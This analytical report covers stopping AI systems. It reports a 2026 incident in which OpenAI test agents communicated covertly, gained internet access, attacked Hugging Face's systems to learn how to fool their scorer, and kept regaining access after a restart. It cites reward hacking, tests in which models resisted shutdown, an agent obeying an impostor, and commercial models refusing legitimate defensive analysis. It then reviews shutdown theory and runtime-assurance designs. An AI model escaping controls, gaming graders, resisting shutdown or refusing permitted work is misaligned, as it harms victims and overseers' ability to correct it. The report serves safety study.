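| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents, tells Hugging Face and stops active ExploitGym runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
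| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who the attacker was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. These steps protected the company's own systems, but it could not switch off agents running on OpenAI's computers.

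Safeguards on other models slowed the defenders. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused much of the work because their filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had just come back online with a stricter classifier. Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

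Hugging Face's defence was probably not the only reason the attack faded. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, used OpenAI's records to reconstruct the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. By the morning of 12 July, many of their test runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified, and activity against Hugging Face had dropped significantly. Part of the attack therefore ended because the agents ran out of time.

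The investigation also changed the explanation of the agents' goal. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An error in the test had given many of them impossible tasks. The finding fits the concern that training can teach models to pursue the grader's approval, although here the agents were guessing at what the grader would check.

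Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the company responded. OpenAI could also redact confidential details from their report. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore depends largely on the company's own statements. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

### Detection, authority and restart

An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and people traced it to the right test but judged that the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 23 days later, after the victim had made a public announcement. One team had noticed the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp its significance in early July. The people who could have ordered a stop lacked the full information, and OpenAI apparently had no agreed trigger,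 such as any unauthorised internet access, that would have required one.

An automatic reviewer might have helped. OpenAI uses one to check agents' actions in its products but had left it out of the tests. When OpenAI later ran it on a set of transcripts from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. But this does not show how staff would have handled the warnings, and they had already set aside one alert.

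New legal powers would not have fixed this failure. OpenAI owned the computers, controlled the test and could have ended it at any time, so the 27 June failure is like Perez's 340 cases in which someone could have stopped a system but did not. In June, by contrast, the government was willing to act but had no law designed for stopping an AI system. It relied on export controls, which are poorly suited to the concern that people of any nationality might bypass the safeguards. Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of the forty legal and policy instruments surveyed.

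Both cases also show how much depends on what people repair before they restart a system. Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI closed the known flaws in its software store and withdrew the credentials that agents had shared, but it did not change the agents. OpenAI reported that the model had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. Some training tasks had also rewarded cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program copied it instead and earned the reward. The repairs left whatever the model had learned in its weights, and within a day of the restart agents found another way to communicate and get online.

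The evidence for the Fable restart was better because a US government testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards. But the repair targeted one reported technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. Even if the tests showed that this fault was fixed, they could not show that the next one would be harmless.

OpenAI tightened its controls after 20 July by moving the model's weights into restricted storage. It now re-enables each use only after separate conditions on network access, monitoring and review are met. Cleaning up was still difficult. Agents in a later test run had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain control of the software store. On 29 July, six days after reporting that it had shut down all work with that family of models, OpenAI found another version still running.

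## Would a learning system let itself be stopped?

Training can give a system an incentive to avoid being stopped, even if it has no survival instinct, because a stopped system earns no more reward. Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the sum is 10. If someone stops the system after three steps, the sum is only 2.71. Behaviour that makes stops rarer therefore scores better on average, and training strengthens it.

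A learning system can also have a motive to stop when continuing brings losses. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose.

A motive to resist shutdown matters only if the system can act on it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which can't because it has no information about its off switch and no moves that affect it. An agent that can browse the web, write to people and copy files to other servers has many such moves.

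### Learning from interruptions

Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied what a system learns from having been stopped. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more important and so earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors. The robot learns to stay inside and sort, although its owner still values the outdoor work more.

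Orseau and Armstrong warn that the seemingly easy fix of deleting the interrupted trips from the training data probably introduces a bias of its own. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded examples with invalid tool calls.

Their own solution treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's choice, and not as an event in its surroundings. Let π be the learned policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Let π_INT be the policy that the button imposes, such as standing still. I(s) is 1 where the button calls for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and θ is the chance that the call takes effect. The robot then acts on the mixture:

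θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

The learning rule must then ignore the replaced choices. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new one:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

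Here r is the reward just earned and s′ is the state the robot has reached. Q-learning takes the maximum over every action a′ available in s′, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if the button forced it.

A one-job version of the warehouse shows the difference. Sorting earns 0.6 at once. Going out earns nothing, but then carrying a box in from the yard earns 1. On half the trips, the button forces the robot to stand still in the yard, which earns nothing and ends the job. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1, and suppose both methods have already learned on dry days that going out is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

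| Estimated value of going out | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Before any interruption | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| After one interrupted trip | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| After a normal trip that follows | 0.900 | 0.819 |
| Average after many trips | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| Better choice, with sorting at 0.6 | Go out | Sort |

On the interrupted trip, Q-learning still uses the value of carrying a box, the best action open to the robot in the yard. Sarsa uses the value of standing still, which is zero. Sarsa's final estimate of 0.45 accurately predicts what trips earn when interruptions continue, so the robot learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this bias with a small change to Sarsa. After an interruption, the modified version updates the table with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

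The guarantee depends on how engineers represent the stop in training. If someone cut the robot's power while it was heading to the door, ending the trip with no reward, Q-learning would average in those zeros, and its estimate of the trip's value would also fall to 0.45. The method keeps stops from lowering the estimate only when the system reaches the same state as usual and the button replaces its action there.

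The proof also requires the robot to keep exploring every action in every state, which it can't do if the button always works. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and rise towards it. In one of their schedules, θ is 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state. With c = 1, the button would still fail on one press in a hundred after 10,000 visits. A smaller c makes failures rarer but also slows exploration. This might suit a robot that people often steer away from minor trouble, but few people would accept it for an emergency stop.

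Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. This counters the strong claim that any sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption. They leave open whether all policy-search methods can be interruptible. These methods, which include the usual reinforcement learning for language models, adjust behaviour directly towards whatever scored well, without a table of values.

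The method in *Safely Interruptible Agents* is not enough for two other cases. The paper points out that a system with a nightly shutdown should prepare for it, for instance by not starting a payment it can't finish, but the proof covers systems that act as if they won't be interrupted again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes up the other case, groups of agents that learn side by side. Each agent's surroundings include the others, so an agent that is never interrupted can still adapt to its neighbours' interruptions.

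### The off-switch game

A system may also have information about off switches without having experienced one, as a language model does when its training text describes them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) works out when such a system would do best not to disable its off switch. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had earlier summed up the worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a system can't finish its task once it has been switched off.

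The robot in their game aims to do whatever the human values most, but is uncertain of the value, U, that the human would place on its planned action. If the robot bypasses the switch and acts, it can expect E[U]. If it turns itself off, it gets 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. A human who always judges correctly presses the switch exactly when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the better of the other two options. The same inequality showed why a firm would value an override over its purchasing agent, but here it gives the robot itself a reason to keep the switch working.

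Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human blocks the action in the bad case.

If the human errs at a rate ε, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 20 × ε, or 9 − 11ε. Waiting beats acting only if ε is below 2/11, about 0.18. This limit shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more certain that its plan is good.

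| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Highest human error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain of the human's preferences gains nothing by waiting and loses something whenever the human might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that such a robot does best to wait only if the human never errs. This is troubling for systems that learn with little oversight, because more experience will usually make them more certain, whether or not the certainty is justified. People most need to be able to stop a system when it is wrongly certain.

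Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U proceed, the advantage of waiting is:

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

The slope π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human responds to the action's value. A person who presses the switch more or less at random only adds to the second term. Sometimes the robot should not wait, as when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about its task, and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

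Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot excessively uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, adding more uncertainty than the evidence warranted gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but lowered the value of what it did. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as an agent with many tools does.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that the game treated the human as an irrational player and relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as the normal distribution. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, kept the central result under a different account of human error. They proved that if people make mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty about their preferences never does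 best by deferring to them. Deferring may or may not be best for a robot with some uncertainty.

They also found that ordinary training can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask reviewers which of two answers is better without letting them say that the two can't be compared. A reviewer torn between a kind answer and a blunt, accurate one may choose differently on different days. A system that learns from those choices treats the inconsistency as error, which lowers the value it assigns to deferring to people.

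The more serious weakness is the assumption that the robot's only goal is to serve the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a switch that goes off at random, as when lightning strikes, carries no information about U. In the example above, a random press with probability 0.1 would cut the value of waiting to 6.3, so acting would be better. The late o3 checkpoints that sided with their grader may be closer to this case. For a system that pursues a test score, a person's stop command gives little information about how to raise the score and removes the chance to earn it.

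The game also has only one round, in which the human's decision is the robot's only evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more by itself, and then decide whether to go ahead.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, asks whether developers could make a system accept being shut down whatever its other goals are, since they may fail to give it the goal of serving people. The "shutdown problem" is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems that suggest the last requirement conflicts with the first two.

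The First Theorem connects an agent's preferences with whether it tampers with its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Suppose that these choices make the chance of a press 50%, 10% and 90%, and that the agent values carrying on at 8 and shutting down at 3. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5.5, trying to prevent the press 7.5 and trying to cause it 3.5, so the agent tries to prevent it. If the agent instead valued carrying on at 3 and shutting down at 8, it would try to cause the press.

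Thornley's proof requires six conditions, most of which look harmless, and doesn't need numerical values. The agent's preferences must be transitive, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. It must favour higher chances of better outcomes and plan at least one step ahead. Its ranking of two options can't depend on what else is available, and it must be indifferent to moving probability between equally good outcomes. The most disputed condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not the tampering itself.

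The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between shutting down and carrying on, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent can rarely be neutral in this way. Imagine an agent that looks for facts in either a short run or a long one, and finds between zero and five. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. Suppose it is neutral between a short run with four facts and a long run with three. It must then prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with four, because it prefers four facts to three in a long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, it can be neutral about six at most. This result assumes that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them.

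The Third Theorem gives reason to doubt that an agent would avoid tampering just because it takes time and effort the agent could use for its task. To be useful, an agent must be patient enough to give up something now for more later. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one. Thornley shows that, if adding a final step in which it finds nothing makes no difference to it, this agent would also give up the 50 facts to delay its shutdown by a step and find the 101. A more patient agent would give up more for the same delay, and most long tasks require patience.

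Developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that they could tell whether the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block a person's path to the button may still hide behaviour that would lead someone to press it, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Training against each trick separately may teach the agent to avoid only those tricks, not tampering in general. Even a general aversion might be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it meets an unusually large opportunity.

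In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog that prefers to eat something foul off the pavement may still drop it when told to. A request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on could do great harm, so an agent that gives weight to such harm may now rank shutting down higher. Tampering after a request also means defying it, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes won't be indifferent between defying a request and obeying it. Such an agent therefore breaks the most disputed of Thornley's conditions.

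This reply refutes the claim that the theorems alone show that agents will resist. That conclusion also requires the premise that an agent will care too little about human wishes or badly misunderstand them, and Thorstad is right that this premise needs its own defence. But Thorstad is concerned with existential catastrophes, where an urgent warning is strong evidence of harm. A clerk who halts an invoice agent without explanation gives it much weaker evidence. The reply also relies on the assumption that limits the off-switch game, because it applies only to agents whose training has made human wishes matter to them.

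Thorstad also criticises a related argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about situations that training never covered. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its past experience. For each such goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, there is another that swaps the rewards for shutdown and some lasting active state, and so favours carrying on if the agent is patient enough. If there are many such states, most of the goals oppose shutdown. Thorstad objects that trained models apply what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either. This is a good objection to treating all the goals as equally likely. It also suggests, as Thorstad accepts, that training should include many stop requests, so that new ones resemble those the model was trained on.

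Thornley is exploring a different solution, an agent that can't rank runs of different lengths. In later work that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds without tending to lengthen or shorten the run, and the agents learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects to the resulting loss of performance. Even if a longer run offers a thousand more coins, a neutral agent chooses it no more often than a short one. The loss has no upper limit, and developers would have to accept it in every task where extra time helps, including many in which nobody wants to stop the agent.

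### Obedience before everything, or shutdown as the goal

Benavoli and colleagues show why no fixed bonus for obeying the stop command is enough. A long enough list of unfinished tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. If obeying earns 100 points and each unfinished task is worth 10, the agent scores more by stopping when nine tasks are left, but more by carrying on when eleven are left. An infinite bonus fails for a different reason. Infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 10, so the agent can no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a poor one.

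Their solution is to give the agent two separate scores. The first records whether it has followed the current command about shutting down, and the second measures its work. The agent considers the second score only when its options tie on the first, so no amount of work can outweigh a stop command, and it can still choose sensibly among tasks. The first score rewards stopping after a stop command and carrying on otherwise, so the agent has no reason to press its own shutdown button.

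This ordering meets the requirements mathematically, but developers still have to build it into a real system. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn it from examples of human choices. If the examples leave out whether anyone had asked for a stop, the agent may come to always favour shutdown or never favour it. They prefer to build the first score into the design and train only the second. That is feasible for a system with an explicit scoring formula, but a large language model chooses its actions through billions of weights, and its developers have no such formula to edit.

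Absolute priorities also cause problems under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of death. They think a stop command is clear enough to avoid this problem, and it usually is, but an agent could be unsure whether a command has been given or has arrived intact. If even a tiny chance of missing one outweighs all its work, the agent might do nothing but check for stop commands.

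Even a perfectly obedient agent can do harm by stopping. Benavoli and colleagues accept this and rely on "surrounding infrastructure" to bring the system to a safe state, so their result covers only the agent's willingness to stop.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the system's main goal, with useful work second. A system too weak to reach the off switch does the useful work instead, while one strong enough to break out of its confinement turns itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high.

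The design puts the system in two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments, with the off switch between them. Engineers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that a system with any dangerous ability can get out of the inner one. If they fear that the system could gain free access to the internet, for example, they set up a public web page that shuts the system down the first time it visits. If they fear manipulation, they can supply puzzles about other people's beliefs that are easier to solve than manipulating a real person. Unlike a system that may try to avoid ordinary tripwires, this one would look for a tripwire to set off.

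Conitzer warns that the system might make large changes in the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeds. If its training has also taught it to finish every task it gets, it might postpone the shutdown until the work is done. It would be useless if it spent all its time trying to shut itself down, and if it succeeded after years of good service, it could strand the people who had come to depend on it.

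Conitzer's informal proof that the valve would prevent dangerous systems depends on four assumptions. Engineers must foresee every dangerous ability and make each one open the inner sandbox. Abilities must grow gradually enough for a developer to test a system that can reach the switch before building a dangerous one. That system must then press the switch at once. Finally, people must respond to the shutdown by building nothing stronger. Perez objects that no engineer can guarantee the last assumption, and OpenAI's quick restart of its hacking tests in July 2026 supports the objection. A developer in a race could likewise treat a self-shutdown as a fault and fix it by strengthening the inner sandbox.

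The third assumption, that developers can give a system exactly the goal they choose, is no easier to meet. If they could do that reliably, much of the original problem would disappear. Conitzer presents the valve as an addition to other safeguards, which is a more plausible use for it. Even in that role, by Thornley's First Theorem, a system that prefers to be off will try to get the shutdown button pressed, so engineers must make the harmless way of doing so the easiest.

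### Resistance and over-obedience in practice

Some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown in contrived tests. These tests show that resistance is possible, but they do not measure how common it is. Thorstad notes that in a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions stopped three leading models from interfering. Thorstad also notes that shutdown would not have prevented any serious harm in the main study.

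Rates of misbehavior are much lower in more realistic settings. Perez reports a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, *The Shadow Self* (2026), built from everyday, harmless scenarios. Models misbehaved in 15.8% of cases where the motive was to resist shutdown, one of the lowest rates among the motives tested, compared with 26% where the motive was to save effort. Perez makes the comparison with the contrived tests, and differences in models and tasks may explain part of the gap. Nearly one case in six is still too many for a control that people rely on in an emergency, but this rate comes from test scenarios, and nobody has measured how often deployed agents resist a stop.

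Perez also treats the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that AI systems now resist being stopped outside the laboratory, but those agents were mainly looking for a way to fool their automatic scorer. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will evade controls that stand between them and a reward than that they seek to keep running. The difference may matter little to the person trying to stop them, because an agent that has moved to another machine in pursuit of a score will keep running there when someone shuts down the first machine.

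Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues. A stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. It had identified him mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation.

Most of the theory doesn't address this fault, because it assumes that only the legitimate user can press the button. In Thornley's terms, the agent behaved well because it shut down when asked and had not tried to cause the request. Giving stop commands absolute priority would make the fault worse, because an attacker who could imitate the owner could then override every other instruction. Orseau and Armstrong anticipated the problem. They wanted systems to be interruptible only in ways that their designers had specified, and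 suggested using a digitally signed message, which an impostor can't produce without the owner's secret key.

The model is poorly suited to make that check, because someone who can talk it into shutting down may also talk it into accepting a false identity. Perez points out that a model's output takes effect only through the conventional software that runs it. That software can verify a signature before it acts on a stop command, and it can cut off the model's accounts and connections without the model's cooperation.

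## Can a learning system be brought to a safe state from outside?

Stopping an agent abruptly can do more damage than stopping it gradually. Makers of industrial machines face the same choice, and the standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so the machine comes to rest without control. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterward.

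Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a manual for robot arms, lists all three categories. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, only categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency, and category 2 is for changing the operating mode. This is probably because a category 2 stop leaves the motors live, so the machine still depends on its power supply and controller, either of which may have caused the emergency. Schneider Electric explains that designers choose the category by assessing the risks of the particular machine.

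The stop categories have rough equivalents for an agent that pays invoices. A category 0 stop would end its program immediately, perhaps after it makes a payment but before it records it. A category 1 stop would let it record the payment and then close its accounts. A category 2 stop would pause it with its bank access intact, which is convenient for maintenance but risky if a hijacker can end the pause. If the agent is emptying the firm's account, category 0 is still the best choice, because the firm can correct its books more easily than it can recover the money.

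Some systems can't safely stop all at once. Perez describes chemical plants, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so a sudden halt can cause the release that operators want to prevent. The plants therefore shut down in a fixed order and have layers of protection. If a person's response to an alarm is not enough, a separate system of sensors, logic and valves takes the plant to a defined safe state once a reading crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection.

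These layers can fail too. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms sounded in 2014, but staff blamed a familiar fault, and a toxic release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Engineers therefore have to protect the shutdown layer as well as the plant, and the same applies to agents like those that took control of OpenAI's software store.

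When AI agents work together, halting one may leave the others acting on its half-finished work. They need coordination similar to that on a railway, where stopping one train endangers the next. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, and then treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On modern trains, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to a place where people can get off safely.

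A system can also leave its safe state after it has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. The train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled about seven miles into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people. A safe state has to last without maintenance, or someone has to know that it needs maintenance.

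### A fallback that takes over in time

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover. At the third call, an automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

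*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism checks the commands of a controller that engineers can't fully verify, and changes or replaces them when necessary. In the F-16, the controller was the pilot, but it can also be a neural network.

A well-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work that Sha published in 2001. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, write that its original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. It works as a loop:

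1. The learned controller reads the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where that action would lead and checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could not, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and the fallback controller acts instead.
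5. Once the system is well clear of danger, the monitor hands control back.

Let x be the current state, and let S be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The switching rule is then:

action = learned(x), if that action leads to a state in S

action = fallback(x), otherwise

A system that starts in S never leaves it, because each step either ends in S or follows the fallback controller, which keeps it there. S excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car going 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

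Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. The fallback controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor decides to switch. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the vehicle needs:

v·t + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks, so the threshold should be 52 metres. Other assumptions can change the threshold much more.

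| Situation | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 10.3 m | 44.1 m | 54.4 m |
| Delay of 1.5 s, as when a person has to react | 30 m | 40 m | 70 m |
| Slippery road that halves the braking rate | 10 m | 80 m | 90 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

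Engineers have to allow for the road and for the worst that the learned controller could do before the monitor takes over. They also need a wider margin for handing control back. If the monitor took over at 52 metres and handed control back at 53, the controllers might alternate rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a system unstable.

Too much caution is also a problem, because a vehicle whose monitor always assumes a slippery road will often brake unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can let the learned controller operate only in states from which engineers can certify that the fallback controller will recover. Their design recalculates this safe region for current conditions and chooses among several fallback controllers. In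 their tests, it kept a mobile robot safe even when they deliberately introduced faults.

Runtime assurance suits learning systems because its guarantee does not depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when that controller changes. For physical machines, this solves much of the problem of approvals that go out of date. A developer could replace the learned controller every five hours, as often as Cursor replaces its coding model, and the same monitor and fallback controller would still cover it.

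*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be as capable as its developers like, but it is allowed to move the machine only under certain conditions. The fallback controller does not need the same abilities. For a delivery robot, a fallback controller that can stop it safely may be enough, even if that controller can't deliver anything.

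The guarantee depends on how accurately the engineers have modeled the machine and its surroundings. If the brakes are worn or the sensors miss an obstacle, the monitor will calculate the wrong margin. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system, but they still want some confidence in the main controller.

The monitor and fallback controller also have to be independent of the part they guard. Nesti and colleagues ran a neural network under Linux on one part of a chip and the safety functions on another, and a small, trusted program kept the two apart. The monitor could also take over when the network's output arrived late. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and in both the fallback controller managed the network's unsafe behaviour.

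If a neural network misreads a road sign, a second copy of it would probably misread the sign too, so the copy would make a poor fallback controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites this kind of shared fault as a reason to pair a learned component with a simple one that works differently. In many older systems, the fallback was a person. In a report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain that aviation safety still relies on automation handing authority to a pilot. They expect automation to have to handle more of the hazards it now hands to pilots as crews shrink and aircraft become more autonomous.

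Even a perfect monitor of this kind guards only against the dangers in its specification. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work checks for hazards such as collisions and leaving the road, but not whether a high-level command makes sense. A van could avoid all those hazards and still drive into an area closed to it. The framework also checks whether a command would keep the vehicle out of restricted areas and leave it enough of its budget to finish the trip.

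### Safety envelopes for software agents

A safety envelope is the set of limits within which a system may act freely. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) looks for a form of human oversight that does not require a person to approve decisions at machine speed, and compares three kinds of envelope. They differ in how much engineers need to understand about the system's surroundings.

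Engineers can prove that the envelope is safe if they fully understand the dynamics. One set of rules for self-driving cars lets each car drive freely as long as it stays far enough behind the car in front to stop in time, even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it will stop in 25 metres. If the car behind needs 50 metres to stop, the gap must be at least 25 metres. No cars will collide if they all follow the rules.

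Where no such model exists, people can set a rough limit, like the circuit breakers that suspend share trading. Such limits are simple but give a much weaker guarantee, because they aren't based on an understanding of what causes a crash.

Manheim's own proposal, the dynamic safety envelope, lies between the two. Automated tools monitor the system's surroundings for changes, and people adjust the limits at a pace they can manage. Manheim gives the example of a system that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An attacker could write posts that teach it to ban innocent users. If a tool detected a sudden change in the propaganda accounts' behaviour, the system could pause, or keep the new data out of training until someone had reviewed it.

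A regulator or an industry body could set such an envelope instead of the company that runs the system. Manheim knew of no existing example in 2018 and called the idea a stopgap, less safe than a provable envelope. The stopgap also depends on detecting the change, so an attacker who works slowly enough might avoid a review.

Envelopes are hard to define for software agents because agents have no equivalent of a car's distance to an obstacle. A car approaches a wall gradually, but an agent can go from harmless to disastrous in one command. A command that is routine on a test database may be disastrous on the live one. There may also be no fallback action comparable to braking, since no simple controller can recover a leaked document.

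*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts runtime assurance to agents that change cloud infrastructure. A gate holds each proposed change until the change passes an approval procedure. The gate can enforce the procedure strictly, but the judgement about whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic. The guarantee is weaker than the one for the braking vehicle, because the procedure can approve a harmful change even when the gate works correctly.

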